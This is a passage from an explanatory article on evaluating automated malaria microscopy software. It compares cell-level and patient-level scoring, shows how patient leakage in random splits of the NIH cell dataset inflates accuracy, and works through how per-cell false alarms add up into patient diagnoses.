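# Cell-level versus patient-level evaluation of automated malaria microscopy

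## What a malaria slide examination decides and what the software scores

Malaria is an infection with *Plasmodium* parasites, which are spread by mosquitoes and multiply inside red blood cells. Five species infect humans, and *P. falciparum* causes most of the deaths. Malaria killed more than 600,000 people in 2020. Fever alone does not distinguish malaria from other illnesses, so the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a test for parasites before treatment. This can be a rapid diagnostic test, a strip that reacts to parasite proteins, or microscopy, in which a trained reader searches a stained drop of blood. In *Digital microscopy and artificial intelligence could profoundly contribute to malaria diagnosis*, Beck (2022) reported that strips made up about 75% of malaria tests in sub-Saharan Africa in 2017, while India screened about 114 million suspected cases by microscopy and 20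 million with strips. Microscopy remains in use partly because strips cannot count parasites, and because some parasites have lost the gene for the protein that most strips detect.

Microscopy also needs skilled readers, who are scarce in many poor regions and lose practice where malaria becomes rare, so researchers have built software to read the slides. A human reader decides whether a patient has parasites and, if so, which species and how many. Much of the software only classifies whether a single cell or dark spot in a photograph is a parasite.

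### Thick and thin smears

A technician normally makes two smears (also called films) from the same patient. For the thick smear, WHO's *Microscopy for the detection, identification and quantification of malaria parasites* (2015), a manual for research laboratories, prescribes 6 µL of blood spread evenly over a circle 12 mm across. For the thin smear, the technician spreads a drop of 2–3 µL along the glass with the edge of a second slide. The blood thins towards a feathered edge, where the red cells lie in a single layer.

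Methanol then fixes the thin smear and keeps its red cells whole. The thick smear gets no methanol, so the water in the Giemsa stain bursts its red cells and washes out their haemoglobin, leaving parasites, white cells, platelets and debris against a pale background. The stain, a mixture of eosin and methylene blue, colours the parasite's nucleus red and its cytoplasm blue (WHO, *Giemsa staining of malaria blood films*, 2016).

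Readers use thick smears to find parasites and thin smears to identify the species. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates in its *Blood Specimens* guide that a thick smear concentrates the blood about 30-fold compared with an equal area of thin smear. A thin smear lets the reader identify the species by the shape of the parasite and of the red cell around it. WHO's *Microscopy examination of thick and thin blood films* (2016), the procedure for routine clinics, requires a reader to examine at least 100 thick-smear fields at high magnification before reporting no parasites. A reader who finds parasites examines 100 more fields, in case a second species is present, and then confirms the species on the thin smear.

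The WHO research manual also specifies thin smears for counting parasites at densities above about 16,000 per microlitre, because thick smears lose some parasites during staining and crowded fields are hard to count.

### Counting parasites in blood

Parasitaemia is the density of parasites in the blood, in parasites per microlitre (p/µL). Readers usually obtain it by counting parasites against blood cells, whose own density they know or assume:

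parasites per µL = parasites counted × white cells per µL ÷ white cells counted

On a thin smear, parasites are counted against red cells instead of white cells, and a red cell with several parasites inside counts once. The usual assumptions are 8,000 white cells and 5 million red cells per µL. At 100 p/µL, there is one parasite for every 80 white cells (8,000 ÷ 100), or one for every 50,000 red cells (5,000,000 ÷ 100), which is 0.002% of them. In *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022) take this density as roughly the required limit of detection, the lowest parasitaemia that a reader or a machine must detect consistently.

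Assumed cell counts can give the wrong parasite density. A reader who finds 10 parasites among 500 white cells and assumes 8,000 white cells per µL will report 160 p/µL, but if the patient has 5,000 white cells per µL, the true figure is 100. WHO therefore tells research laboratories to use the patient's own count. Sources also differ on the red cell count they assume. The examination instructions in CDC's *Blood Specimens* use 4 million per µL, which would make 100 p/µL one parasite per 40,000 red cells. Anyone comparing parasitaemia percentages from two papers should first check which red cell count each assumes.

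The same arithmetic gives the volume of blood examined. One hundred thick-smear fields with 20 white cells each contain 2,000 white cells, or a quarter of a microlitre. A patient at 100 p/µL has about 25 parasites in that volume. CDC uses this calculation to derive a sensitivity threshold of 4 p/µL, the density at which a quarter of a microlitre holds one parasite on average. In practice readers do worse, and Beck puts the limit for expert microscopy at 10–50 p/µL. A standard thin-smear count covers 2,000 red cells, or only 0.0004 µL. For a patient at 100 p/µL, that volume would contain a parasite about one time in 25.

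### From photograph to count

Delahunt and colleagues, who build such systems at Global Health Labs, describe the standard approach as "detect, classify, count, then threshold". A camera on a microscope photographs many fields of the smear. The software finds candidate objects, labels each one as a parasite or not, adds up the parasites, and calls the patient positive if the count per microlitre reaches a threshold. The objects are red cells in a thin smear and parasite-like spots in a thick one. Harmless objects that resemble parasites, such as stain debris or platelets, are called distractors.

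*Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection* (Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues, 2018) describes software for thin smears that located the centre of each red cell, traced its outline, and cut it out as a separate picture. A convolutional neural network, an image classifier that learns visual features from labelled examples, then sorted the pictures into parasitized and uninfected. The cell-finding step had a sensitivity of 96.2%, so it missed some cells, and the classifier's score does not count them.

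In thick smears the red cells have burst, so they leave no outlines to trace. Yang, Poostchi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Smartphone-Based Malaria Parasite Detection in Thick Blood Smears*, first removed the white cells from each phone photograph and then took the 500 darkest remaining spots as candidates. A neural network gave each spot a probability of being a parasite, and the software counted those above 0.6. On 30 patients kept out of training, the screening step found 97% of the parasites that an expert had marked, and the network recognised 83% of the parasite patches it received. The two steps together therefore find roughly 80% of the parasites. This figure is approximate because one parasite can produce more than one patch.

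The 0.6 cut-off applies to a single spot. The decision threshold for a patient is separate, and Yang and colleagues did not set one. Their app adds up the parasites across all the photographs and displays the total. Many papers stop earlier. A literature survey in *An optimised YOLOv4 deep learning model for efficient malarial cell detection* found that deep learning work on malaria centres on classifying images of single cells, the third of the five steps.

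### The same results scored per object, per image and per patient

An invented example shows what the usual scores measure. Software examines two thick-smear images from each of four patients, with 50 objects in every image. It counts an image or a patient as positive if it flags at least one object. Patient A is heavily infected, with 19 parasites in each image, and the software flags 18 of them in each. Patient B has only two parasites, both in the first image, and the software misses both. Patients C and D are healthy. The software flags nothing in C's images and four specks of stain in D's first image.

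Every score starts from the confusion matrix, which sorts results into true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Formula | Per object (400) | Per image (8) | Per patient (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | TP / FN / FP / TN | 36 / 4 / 4 / 356 | 2 / 1 / 1 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all | 98% | 75% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90% | 67% | 50% |
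| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 90% | 67% | 50% |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 90% | 67% | 50% |
| AUC | see below | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

All three columns use the same software and slides. They differ in the unit being scored, which changes the correct answer used to judge the software. For instance, B's second image contains no parasites, so an empty result is correct for the image but wrong for B.

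F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. The last row gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) as the threshold changes. In the example, the software flags 36 objects for A, four for D, and none for B or C. A threshold of one flagged object gives 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity. Raising it to five makes D negative and keeps A positive, so specificity rises to 100% while sensitivity stays at 50%. No threshold separates B from C. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Of the four such pairs of patients, A ranks above both healthy patients, and B ties with C and ranks below D, so the AUC is 2.5 ÷ 4, or 0.625. The object column ranks objects only by whether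 they were flagged. A real classifier gives every object a finer score, so its curve has many more points.

Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Yang and colleagues tested their network on 187,500 patches from 30 patients. About 7% of the patches were parasites, and the network's accuracy was 97.3%. Software that labelled every patch as background would have been about 93% accurate but found no parasites.

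### Three meanings of "patient-level"

Authors use "patient-level" for a way of dividing data, for a way of averaging scores, and for a diagnosis.

In a patient-grouped split, all the images from one patient go into either the training set or the test set, so the software cannot benefit from having seen the staining of a test patient's slide. Rajaraman and colleagues cross-validated "at the patient level" this way, with 27,558 cells from 150 infected and 50 healthy people. Their best models reached 95.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.991, both measured per cell, and the study contains no diagnosis of any of the 200 people. *EMFE* (2026), which presents a lighter classifier for the same cells, also groups every split by patient, and its comparison of earlier work lists patient-grouped validation separately from results carried over from cells to patients. It also notes that the infected patients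 supplied cells of both classes, so an "uninfected" cell in this dataset may well come from someone with malaria.

Some researchers compute an object score for each patient separately and then take the mean. Yang and colleagues did so for their screening step, which found 97.0% of all parasites pooled together and 96.6% on average per patient, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Averaging keeps heavily infected patients, who supply most of the parasites in a pool, from dominating the score. Delahunt and colleagues imagine four infected patients, one with 50,000 p/µL and three with 300. Software that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others has a pooled sensitivity of 98%, but the average of the four patients' sensitivities is 25%.

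In that case the software also diagnoses 25% of the patients correctly, but only because it finds either all of a patient's parasites or none. If it found 30% of the parasites in each of the four patients, the average would be 30%, and all four might still test positive.

Yang and colleagues also report a patient-level correlation of 0.99 between the software's parasite counts and the expert's. This is good evidence that the software can rank infected people by how heavily infected they are, though a few very high counts can produce a correlation that high almost by themselves. The correlation does not show that the software can recognise a healthy person, because all 150 people in the dataset had malaria. The published figures imply about 2,900 false detections over 375 test images, or nearly eight per image. If the rate were similar on healthy slides, the software would report some 90 parasites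 in a dozen images from a healthy person.

A patient-level diagnosis is a single positive or negative result for each person, which the evaluators compare with a reference standard, the test they accept as the truth. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated over people, and the group has to include people without malaria. Some papers report both kinds of result. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier system by Mehanian and colleagues that had 91.6% sensitivity and 94.1% specificity on patches and, on patients, detected infections down to about 100 p/µL at 90% specificity.

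The label "patient-level" does not reliably show whether a score counts patients or cells. *Assessment of Deep Learning Models for Cutaneous Leishmania Parasite Diagnosis*, in its review of malaria work, mentions a "patient-level accuracy of 97.47%" for classifying infected red cells. The denominator is a better guide, since a denominator of 27,558 in a study of 200 people must be a number of cells.

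### What a wrong answer costs

A patient whose infection the software misses goes home without antimalarial drugs. Yang and colleagues list the usual consequences as needless antibiotics, a second consultation, and possibly progression to severe malaria. Severe *P. falciparum* malaria can be fatal. A false alarm leads to unnecessary drugs, with side effects such as nausea and abdominal pain. More seriously, the clinician may stop looking for the real cause of the fever. Delahunt and colleagues add that false alarms burden the health system, and give 90% as a typical requirement for patient-level specificity.

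Even at the patient level, false alarms are common. Suppose 10 of 100 feverish patients have malaria, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity per patient. It finds nine of the infected patients, misses one, and wrongly calls nine of the 90 uninfected patients positive, so half of its positive results are wrong. Misidentifying the species also matters, because *P. vivax* and *P. ovale* leave dormant forms in the liver that need separate treatment.

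## Splitting the data by patient and by site

A score for malaria software, whether computed per cell or per patient, should predict how well the software will work on new patients. It can do that only if the test images come from people who contributed nothing to training. In much of the published work on malaria cells, some test images come from patients whose images were also used for training. Most of these papers use the same public dataset, so a reader can trace the problem in some detail.

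### The NIH cell images

The dataset comes from the US National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and most papers call it the NIH malaria dataset. Researchers photographed the thin smears at a hospital in Chittagong, Bangladesh, using a smartphone attached to a microscope, and one expert in Bangkok annotated the images. Rajaraman and colleagues classified its 27,558 cells, which came from 150 infected and 50 uninfected people. Half of the cells (13,779) are parasitized, all with *P. falciparum*.

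That is about 138 cells per person, but the people did not contribute equally. According to *EMFE*, the 50 uninfected people supplied an average of 68 cells each, or about 3,400 in total. The other 10,400 or so "uninfected" cells, three quarters of that class, must therefore come from people with malaria.

Every file name contains a code for the patient, and the National Library of Medicine also supplies lists that match each cell to a patient. The list for parasitized cells has 151 entries for 150 patients, because the researchers photographed one patient's slide under two microscopes. Grouping by entry could therefore put that patient in both the training and test sets. Some copies of the dataset omit the patient codes. The version that comes with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, holds only a picture and a label for each cell, in a single set named "train". Researchers who start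 from that copy have to make their own test set without knowing which cells came from the same patient.

Michael Delves rechecked the dataset because a "relatively large proportion" of the images had the wrong label, and sorted them into five folders, including "unsure", "weird" and "bad segmentation". IEEE DataPort, a data repository, hosts this version.

### How a random split leaks

Data leakage means that information from the test set reaches the model during training. Suppose a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the 27,558 cells for testing. A patient with 138 cells stays out of the test set only if all 138 land in the training set, which has a probability of 0.8^138, or less than one in a trillion. Even for a patient with 20 cells, the probability is only 1%. Kunwar and Dangol (2026), in *Towards Transparent Diagnostics*, checked a random split of the NIH cells and found cells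 from all 200 patients in both the training and test sets.

Cells from one slide share a stain batch, lighting, focus and camera. A network trained on some of them learns what a parasite looks like under that stain, so test cells from the same slide are easier to classify than cells from a new patient. Rajaraman and colleagues attribute their lower scores with a patient-grouped split to staining differences between patients.

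Recognising a slide can also help a network guess whether its cells are infected. Every cell from an uninfected person is uninfected. In the quarter of infected patients with the fewest parasites, an average of 8.6% of a patient's cells in the dataset are parasitized, according to *EMFE*. A network that recognised the slides from both groups and always answered "uninfected" would be right about every cell from the uninfected people and an average of about 91% of the cells from each patient in that quarter, without detecting any parasites. The published comparisons do not separate the effect of this shortcut from the benefit of a familiar stain.

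### How much a random split adds

Rajaraman and colleagues compared the two ways of splitting the data directly. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They did this once with each patient's cells kept together and once with the cells divided individually. Accuracy was 98.6% with the cells divided individually and 95.9%, the figure already mentioned, with patients kept together. The error rate nearly tripled, from 1.4% to 4.1%, when the test patients were new. Sensitivity fell from 98.1% to 94.7% and specificity from 99.2% to 97.2%. Both sets of figures count cells, so the comparison is fair. Even 95.9% may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best layer of each network by comparing results on the same five folds and describe no further test set.

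Hou, He and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *MalariaNet*, where they trained a very small network on the NIH cells three times under each kind of split. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 95.6% when the data were split by patient, but the patient-grouped runs varied by about a percentage point, so this gap alone proves little. They rely instead on the fact that all eight networks they tested scored lower on unseen slides. These results are not independent, since the networks share the same 200 slides, but it would be odd for all eight scores to drop by chance.

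Under the random split, each component of their network seemed to add 0.4 to 0.8 points of accuracy, but under the grouped split these gains were indistinguishable from noise. A variant with a different final layer had looked 7.0 points better on images from another site. When they retrained both versions without leakage, the advantage shrank to 1.8 points, with a spread of 5.5. A research group that uses random splits may therefore overstate a model's accuracy and, more worryingly, pick the wrong model.

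The size of the effect depends on the dataset. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) describes the same test on two public collections of cervical smear cells, this time keeping all cells cut from one source image or slide in the same split. Scores fell by one point on one collection and by twelve on the other.

| Study | Cells | Split by cell | Split by patient, slide or source image | Gap (points) |
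|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Malaria, NIH | 98.6% | 95.9% | 2.7 |
| Hou and colleagues | Malaria, NIH | 97.1% | 95.6% | 1.5 |
| *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* | Cervical, SIPaKMeD | 97.1% | 96.2% | 1.0 |
| *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* | Cervical, CRIC | 90.5% | 78.4% | 12.1 |

Leakage may not account for all twelve points, because the grouped split also changed the mix of slides in the training set. Subtracting a standard amount cannot correct a score inflated by leakage.

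*EMFE* cites another large drop, from 96.9% to 78.0%, as evidence of leakage, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of image patches that the network classified correctly, and the second is the share of people whom the software diagnosed correctly. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Malaria Screener*, took both from a 2019 workshop paper by Yang, Yu and colleagues, *Smartphone-Supported Malaria Diagnosis Based on Deep Learning*, which covers thick smears from 200 people. The researchers used the same patient-level split for both figures, so leakage cannot explain the drop, which arises between classifying objects and diagnosing patients.

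The mistake is easy to make because Yu and colleagues include a "patient-level" row in two tables, with counts of people in one and counts of cells in the other.

### What patient-grouped tests give

Accuracy stays high when researchers put all of a patient's cells in either the training set or the test set. The classifier in *EMFE* measures five properties of each cell, such as the number, area and colour saturation of its dark spots, and passes them to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It reached 94.6% accuracy over 20 patient-grouped folds. Within each fold, the researchers chose the classifier's settings using only the training patients, and their program stopped if any patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They also retrained three neural networks on the same folds, which reached 97.0% (DenseNet121), 96.8% (ResNet50) and 96.7% (MobileNetV2). Each network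 beat the five-feature classifier in every fold. *EMFE* contains no matching run with a random split, so these figures show the accuracy under a sound split of this dataset, but not how much patient leakage would raise it.

The researchers also trained the classifier on 160 patients and tested it once on the other 40, where it classified 94.3% of 5,643 cells correctly. This is more a consistency check than new evidence, since those 40 patients are among the 200 in the main analysis. The reported uncertainty is more useful. The researchers resampled the 40 patients with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the accuracy each time, which gave a 95% interval of 92.6% to 95.8%. Treating the cells as independent would give roughly 93.7% to 94.9%, which is less than half as wide. The classifier's results on cells from the same patient tend to be similar, so the cell count exaggerates how much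 evidence there is.

Kunwar and Dangol also kept all of each patient's cells in the same set, with 160 patients for training and 40 for testing, and their best model reached 98.0%. They stopped training based on validation accuracy but describe no third group of patients, so they probably used the 40 test patients to decide when to stop. That would weaken the score as a test on unseen patients. Their ResNet18 scored 96.9% with one training recipe and 97.9% with another, a difference close to the gap Hou and colleagues found between random and patient-grouped splits. Comparing one paper's random-split score with another paper's grouped score therefore cannot measure leakage.

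### Random splits in recent papers

*PathoSafe*, another 2026 paper that uses the NIH cells, calls the random cell split "near-universal" on this dataset. Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026) used this split in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*. They trained two networks and then adjusted the score above which a cell counts as parasitized, to miss fewer parasites. They chose the cut-off that maximised F2 on a validation set. F2 is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The new cut-off raised the deeper network's sensitivity from 91.4% to 97.0%, so it missed 61 of the 2,067 parasitized test cells instead of 177. The published F2 score implies that it also flagged about 170 of the 2,067 uninfected cells as parasitized.

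Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer parasites is a sensible aim for a screening tool. But Dehbi and colleagues split the cells 70:15:15 by image, so nearly every patient will have cells in the training, validation and test sets. A cut-off chosen on cells from the test patients' own slides will suit the test cells better than it would suit a new patient's cells. The researchers acknowledge that their test set may not be independent. They say the public release has no patient identifiers, but the National Library of Medicine's release has them in the file names and in the lists.

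Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used five-fold cross-validation that balances the two classes in each fold, and mention no grouping by patient. They report 27,560 training images and 15,832 test images, which they attribute to Rajaraman and colleagues' release. That release holds only 27,558 images, so some or all of the test images may be copies of training images.

### Why a new clinic is harder than a new patient

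A patient-grouped split of the NIH cells still tests the software on the same hospital, staining routine, type of phone and parasite species that it trained on. In *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*, Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv5, a network that finds objects in whole photographs, on thin-smear fields from the Chittagong hospital that supplied the NIH cells. They then tested it on Chittagong patients excluded from training and on patients from three other hospitals, one of them in a region where malaria is endemic.

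| Test set | Patients | Accuracy per cell | Sensitivity per cell | Accuracy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chittagong (NIH) | 60 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 89.2% |
| Hospital A | 24 | 97.9% | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| Hospital B | 50 | 97.0% | 62.1% | 83.8% |
| Hospital C (endemic region) | 14 | 97.1% | 52.4% | 80.7% |

At Hospital A the software missed more than 60% of the infected cells, but its accuracy per cell fell by only about one point. The published figures imply that only 3–5% of the cells in these images were infected, so accuracy per cell is again uninformative and sensitivity is the more useful measure. Sensitivity is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 12 to 15 points at the three new hospitals.

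Guillon and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It distinguished Chittagong from Hospital A with 95% accuracy, so the images differ detectably between sites. It is less certain that these differences caused the missed parasites, because the hospital collections contain several *Plasmodium* species and the Chittagong collection contains only *P. falciparum*. Guillon and colleagues attribute most of the loss to lower confidence scores on unfamiliar images, which leave real parasites below a fixed cut-off, and this is one reason to set thresholds separately for each clinic.

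Adding images from Hospital A to the software's training set raised the sensitivity there from 38.8% to 68.6%, and about 200 images gave nearly all of the benefit. The same images raised sensitivity much less at the other two hospitals, by 6.5 points at Hospital B and 2.7 points at Hospital C.

In *Towards Field-Ready AI-based Malaria Diagnosis*, the same group (Guillon, Biga and colleagues, 2025) then tried to adapt a detector to five sites in sequence, again keeping each patient's images together. Without adaptation, sensitivity per cell dropped from nearly 80% at the first site to under 40% at the second. The second dataset has 193 patients and 965 images, the same size as the Chittagong collection in the 2024 study. If it is the same collection, software trained at a working hospital did badly on the public benchmark, so performance drops in both directions. Averaged over the five sites,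 the unadapted detector had 98.2% accuracy and 57.2% sensitivity.

Continual learning means training on new data in stages while trying not to lose what the model learned before. One method kept up to 125 images from each earlier site and mixed them into later training. With randomly chosen images, this raised average sensitivity to 80.9%, close to the 84.3% from retraining on everything. Another method, which restricted changes to the network's important weights, lowered it to 24.2%, worse than no adaptation. These results come from sites that supplied some training images, so performance at a sixth clinic remains untested. Two of the test sets were also small, with only four and five patients.

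Clinics differ in many ways at once, so *EMFE* tested single changes by digitally altering the 5,643 held-out cell images and rerunning the trained classifier. Moderate changes in brightness and hue lowered accuracy by two points or less. With contrast reduced by 30%, the classifier called almost every cell parasitized, with 100% sensitivity and 0.4% specificity. Specificity fell to 12.7% with strong blurring and to 18.1% with a much lower resolution. *EMFE* attributes these failures to the classifier's reliance on local contrast to find dark spots. The method also finds the cell's edge with a fixed brightness cut-off against a black background, so changes that lighten the background may disrupt that step too. Neural networks could fail differently. Nobody could have predicted this classifier's failures from its 94.3% score on the unaltered cells, even though the data were properly split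 by patient.

### A checklist for spotting leakage

A reader can usually answer these questions from a paper's methods section and its tables.

1. **What did the researchers divide?** "Stratified", "random 80/20" or "image-level", with no mention of patients, almost always means that they divided cells. Look for the number of patients in each set and a statement that none appears twice.
2. **Are the class counts suspiciously neat?** Whole patients rarely add up to exactly equal numbers of parasitized and uninfected cells. Dehbi and colleagues' test set has 2,067 of each, while Kunwar and Dangol's 40 patients supplied 2,476 and 2,761.
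3. **Where did the images come from?** If the paper used a copy without patient codes, it should say how the researchers recovered them. A total above 27,558 for the NIH cells suggests duplicates, or augmented images (rotated or recoloured copies) made before the split.
4. **Is there a third group of patients?** Decisions about when to stop training, which model to keep and where to set the cut-off need patients who are in neither the training set nor the test set.
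5. **Is cell accuracy on the NIH set above 99%?** The patient-grouped results in this section run from about 94% to 98%. A model that agrees with 99.5% of the original labels is also reproducing most of the labelling mistakes.
6. **Do both sides of a comparison count the same thing?** A fall from cell accuracy to patient accuracy is not evidence of leakage.
7. **How did the researchers calculate the uncertainty?** They should resample patients. An interval based on thousands of cells from 40 people is too narrow.
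8. **Did any test clinic stay out of development entirely?** It should have supplied no images for training, for choosing the model or for setting the cut-off. If the software needs local images before use, the test patients must be different people from those who supplied them.

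## Turning cell results into a patient result

Even when every test patient is new to the software, it labels individual cells, but a clinic needs one answer per patient. The simplest rule is to call a patient infected if the software flags any cell. That works for a reader who almost never mistakes a speck of stain for a parasite, but published classifiers make this mistake too often for the rule to work.

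### How false alarms add up

Let r be the chance that the software flags an uninfected cell, and n the number of cells it examines from a healthy person. It passes one cell correctly with probability 1 − r. If its errors are independent, it passes all n cells with probability (1 − r)^n, so

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − r)^n

*EMFE* gives real values for both numbers. Its five-feature classifier flagged 565 of the 13,779 uninfected cells in the NIH dataset, so r is 4.1%, and the 50 uninfected people supplied an average of 68.3 cells each. Since 0.959^68.3 is about 0.057, the formula predicts that 94% of uninfected people will have at least one flagged cell. In the dataset, 43 of the 50 did, or 86%. The classifier's specificity was therefore 95.9% per cell but 14% per patient.

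The formula also gives the highest error rate acceptable under a given rule. To leave 90% of healthy people without a false alarm, r must be no higher than 1 − 0.9^(1/n), which is roughly 0.105 ÷ n. For 68 cells that is 0.15%, about 27 times lower than the classifier's rate. For the 2,000 red cells of a standard thin-smear count it is 0.005%, or one mistake in 19,000 cells. Examining more blood makes the software more likely to find a parasite, but also more likely to raise a false alarm.

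The same arithmetic makes infected patients easier to detect. The classifier recognised 93.4% of parasitized cells, so if its misses were independent, it would miss all three parasitized cells in a sample containing three only about three times in 10,000. A patient with many parasites in the sample is therefore hard to miss, and the rule can require more than one flagged cell.

### Requiring several flagged cells

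*EMFE* tested this on all 200 people in the dataset, using predictions for each person from models that were not trained on that person's cells. Under the rule, a patient counts as positive if the classifier flags at least τ of their cells. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated number of healthy people the rule would flag if each person had 68 cells, each with an independent 4.1% chance of a false alarm.

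| τ | Infected people flagged (of 150) | Sensitivity | Uninfected people flagged (of 50) | Specificity | Uninfected people flagged if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100% | 43 | 14% | 47 |
| 2 | 149 | 99.3% | 31 | 38% | 39 |
| 3 | 148 | 98.7% | 18 | 64% | 27 |
| 5 | 144 | 96.0% | 7 | 86% | 7 |
| 10 | 131 | 87.3% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 95 | 63.3% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Raising the threshold from one flagged cell to five misses six more infected patients but avoids 36 false positives among healthy people. At τ = 10, no healthy person tests positive, but 19 infected people go undetected. These specificities are imprecise because the sample includes only 50 uninfected people. The 95% interval is 74% to 93% at τ = 5 and 93% to 100% at τ = 10. Picking the best row after seeing the table also tunes the rule on the same people meant to test it. *EMFE* describes the exercise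 as retrospective and does not propose any of these rules for clinical use.

The sensitivities are hard to interpret because the 150 infected people supplied about 161 cells each, more than twice as many as the healthy people, and a fixed count of flagged cells is easier to reach with more cells. About 69 of each infected person's 161 cells were uninfected. At a 4.1% error rate, 94% of infected patients would have at least one of these uninfected cells wrongly flagged, so a classifier that missed every parasite would still reach about 94% sensitivity at τ = 1. A rule based on the share of cells flagged, or on a count per microlitre, would avoid this problem.

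A more serious difficulty is that a few dozen cropped cells do not represent a blood film. *EMFE* calls the share of a patient's sampled cells that contain parasites "parasitemia" and divides the infected patients into four groups by it. At τ = 3 the rule missed two infected patients, both in the group with the lowest share. But if the average share in that group, 8.6%, held for all of a patient's red cells, the density would be 430,000 p/µL, some 4,300 times the 100 p/µL that a test must detect. The dataset contains equal numbers of parasitized and uninfected cells, so the share depends on how the dataset's makers chose the cells as well as on how heavily infected the patient was.

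At 100 p/µL, a random sample of 161 red cells would contain a parasite in about one patient in 310. The samples from the other 309 would contain only uninfected cells, and any rule in the table would flag them about as often as it flags samples of the same size from healthy people. The table shows how false alarms accumulate and how changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Its percentages are almost no use for predicting how the classifier would perform on a real film, where infected cells are far rarer.

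### Why the formula overestimates, and when that helps

The formula predicted that 47 healthy people would have a false alarm, and 43 did. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so at least one of the formula's assumptions is probably wrong.

One possible explanation is that *EMFE* put the mean cell count into the formula, which makes the prediction too high if the number of cells varies from person to person. For example, someone who supplied 20 cells has a 57% chance of a false alarm and someone who supplied 116 has a 99% chance, for an average of 78%. If both had supplied the mean of 68 cells, each would have a 94% chance.

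The 4.1% rate may also be wrong for healthy people. About three quarters of the "uninfected" cells came from the slides of infected patients, and some of those cells may contain parasites that the annotator missed. In *Improving Malaria Parasite Detection from Red Blood Cell* (2019), a pathologist re-examined one network's false positives on the NIH cells and judged that 38% were mislabeled parasitized cells. Healthy people have no parasitized cells to mislabel. Delahunt and colleagues recommend measuring false positive rates only on uninfected people for the same reason.

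The table puts limits on the rate among healthy people. The total number of flagged cells equals the number of people with at least one flagged cell, plus the number with at least two, and so on. Because the table skips some rows, it only shows that the total is between 106 and 145 out of about 3,415 cells, or 3.1% to 4.2%. The rate may therefore be lower than the pooled figure, but not by much more than a quarter.

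However, a lower error rate cannot explain the whole table. If errors were independent, a rate of 2.8% would match the 43 people flagged at τ = 1, but only about two people would have five or more false alarms, and seven did. A rate of 4.1% would match the seven but predict more than 43 people flagged at τ = 1. The classifier seems to have made few mistakes on most healthy people and many on some, either because their slides were harder to classify or because they supplied more cells. The published figures cannot separate these two causes, and the evidence is weak because it comes from only 50 people.

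Whole photographs give much clearer evidence of clustering. Guemas, Routier and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic patient-level recognition of four Plasmodium species on thin blood smear*, tested a detector that marks and labels every object in a photograph, including normal red cells and platelets. On 54 uninfected people it produced 100,708 labels, about 1,865 per person, and only 41 of these (0.04%) were parasite labels. All 41 errors occurred in 14 people (26%), whereas errors spread at random would have affected about 53%. The rule classified those 14 people as infected because it required only one parasite label.

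A specificity of 99.96% per label thus became 74% per patient, which is poor, but it would have been 47% without clustering. All 54 uninfected smears came from the Montpellier hospital that had also supplied most of the training smears, so the false alarm rate at an unfamiliar hospital could be higher. The detector called none of the 116 infected people uninfected, but the researchers had included only photographs with at least one parasite for these patients, which makes the result less impressive.

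Slide preparation is a likely cause of clustered errors. Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, trained two detectors on thick-smear photographs from Uganda and Ghana and counted the false positives in each test image. If errors were independent, the variance of these counts would equal their mean, but the variances were 9.5 and 7.8 times the means. The researchers had suspected white blood cells, whose nuclei stain like parasites, but the false positives did not cluster around them, and about 95% overlapped no labelled object. They attribute the false positives to stain debris and other preparation artefacts, and possibly to young parasites that nobody had annotated. Because the counts are per image, they show that errors cluster within photographs but not how much error rates differ between patients.

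Their second detector averaged 3.8 false positives per image. If these errors were independent, about 2% of images would have none. A negative binomial distribution with the same average, which allows for clustering and fitted the counts far better, would leave about a third of images with none. Clustering therefore helps a rule that calls a patient positive on any flagged object, because more patients have no false positives, but it harms a rule that relies on each patient's errors staying close to the average.

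Kassim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Malaria Patients with Plasmodium falciparum and vivax Using Deep Learning*, used a rule of the second kind. They started with the thick-smear collection that Yang and colleagues had used to test their phone software. That collection contained only infected patients, and they added 150 people with *P. vivax* and 50 with no malaria. Their software counts an image as infected if it finds at least two parasites of one species, and classifies a patient as uninfected if more than half of the patient's images are uninfected.

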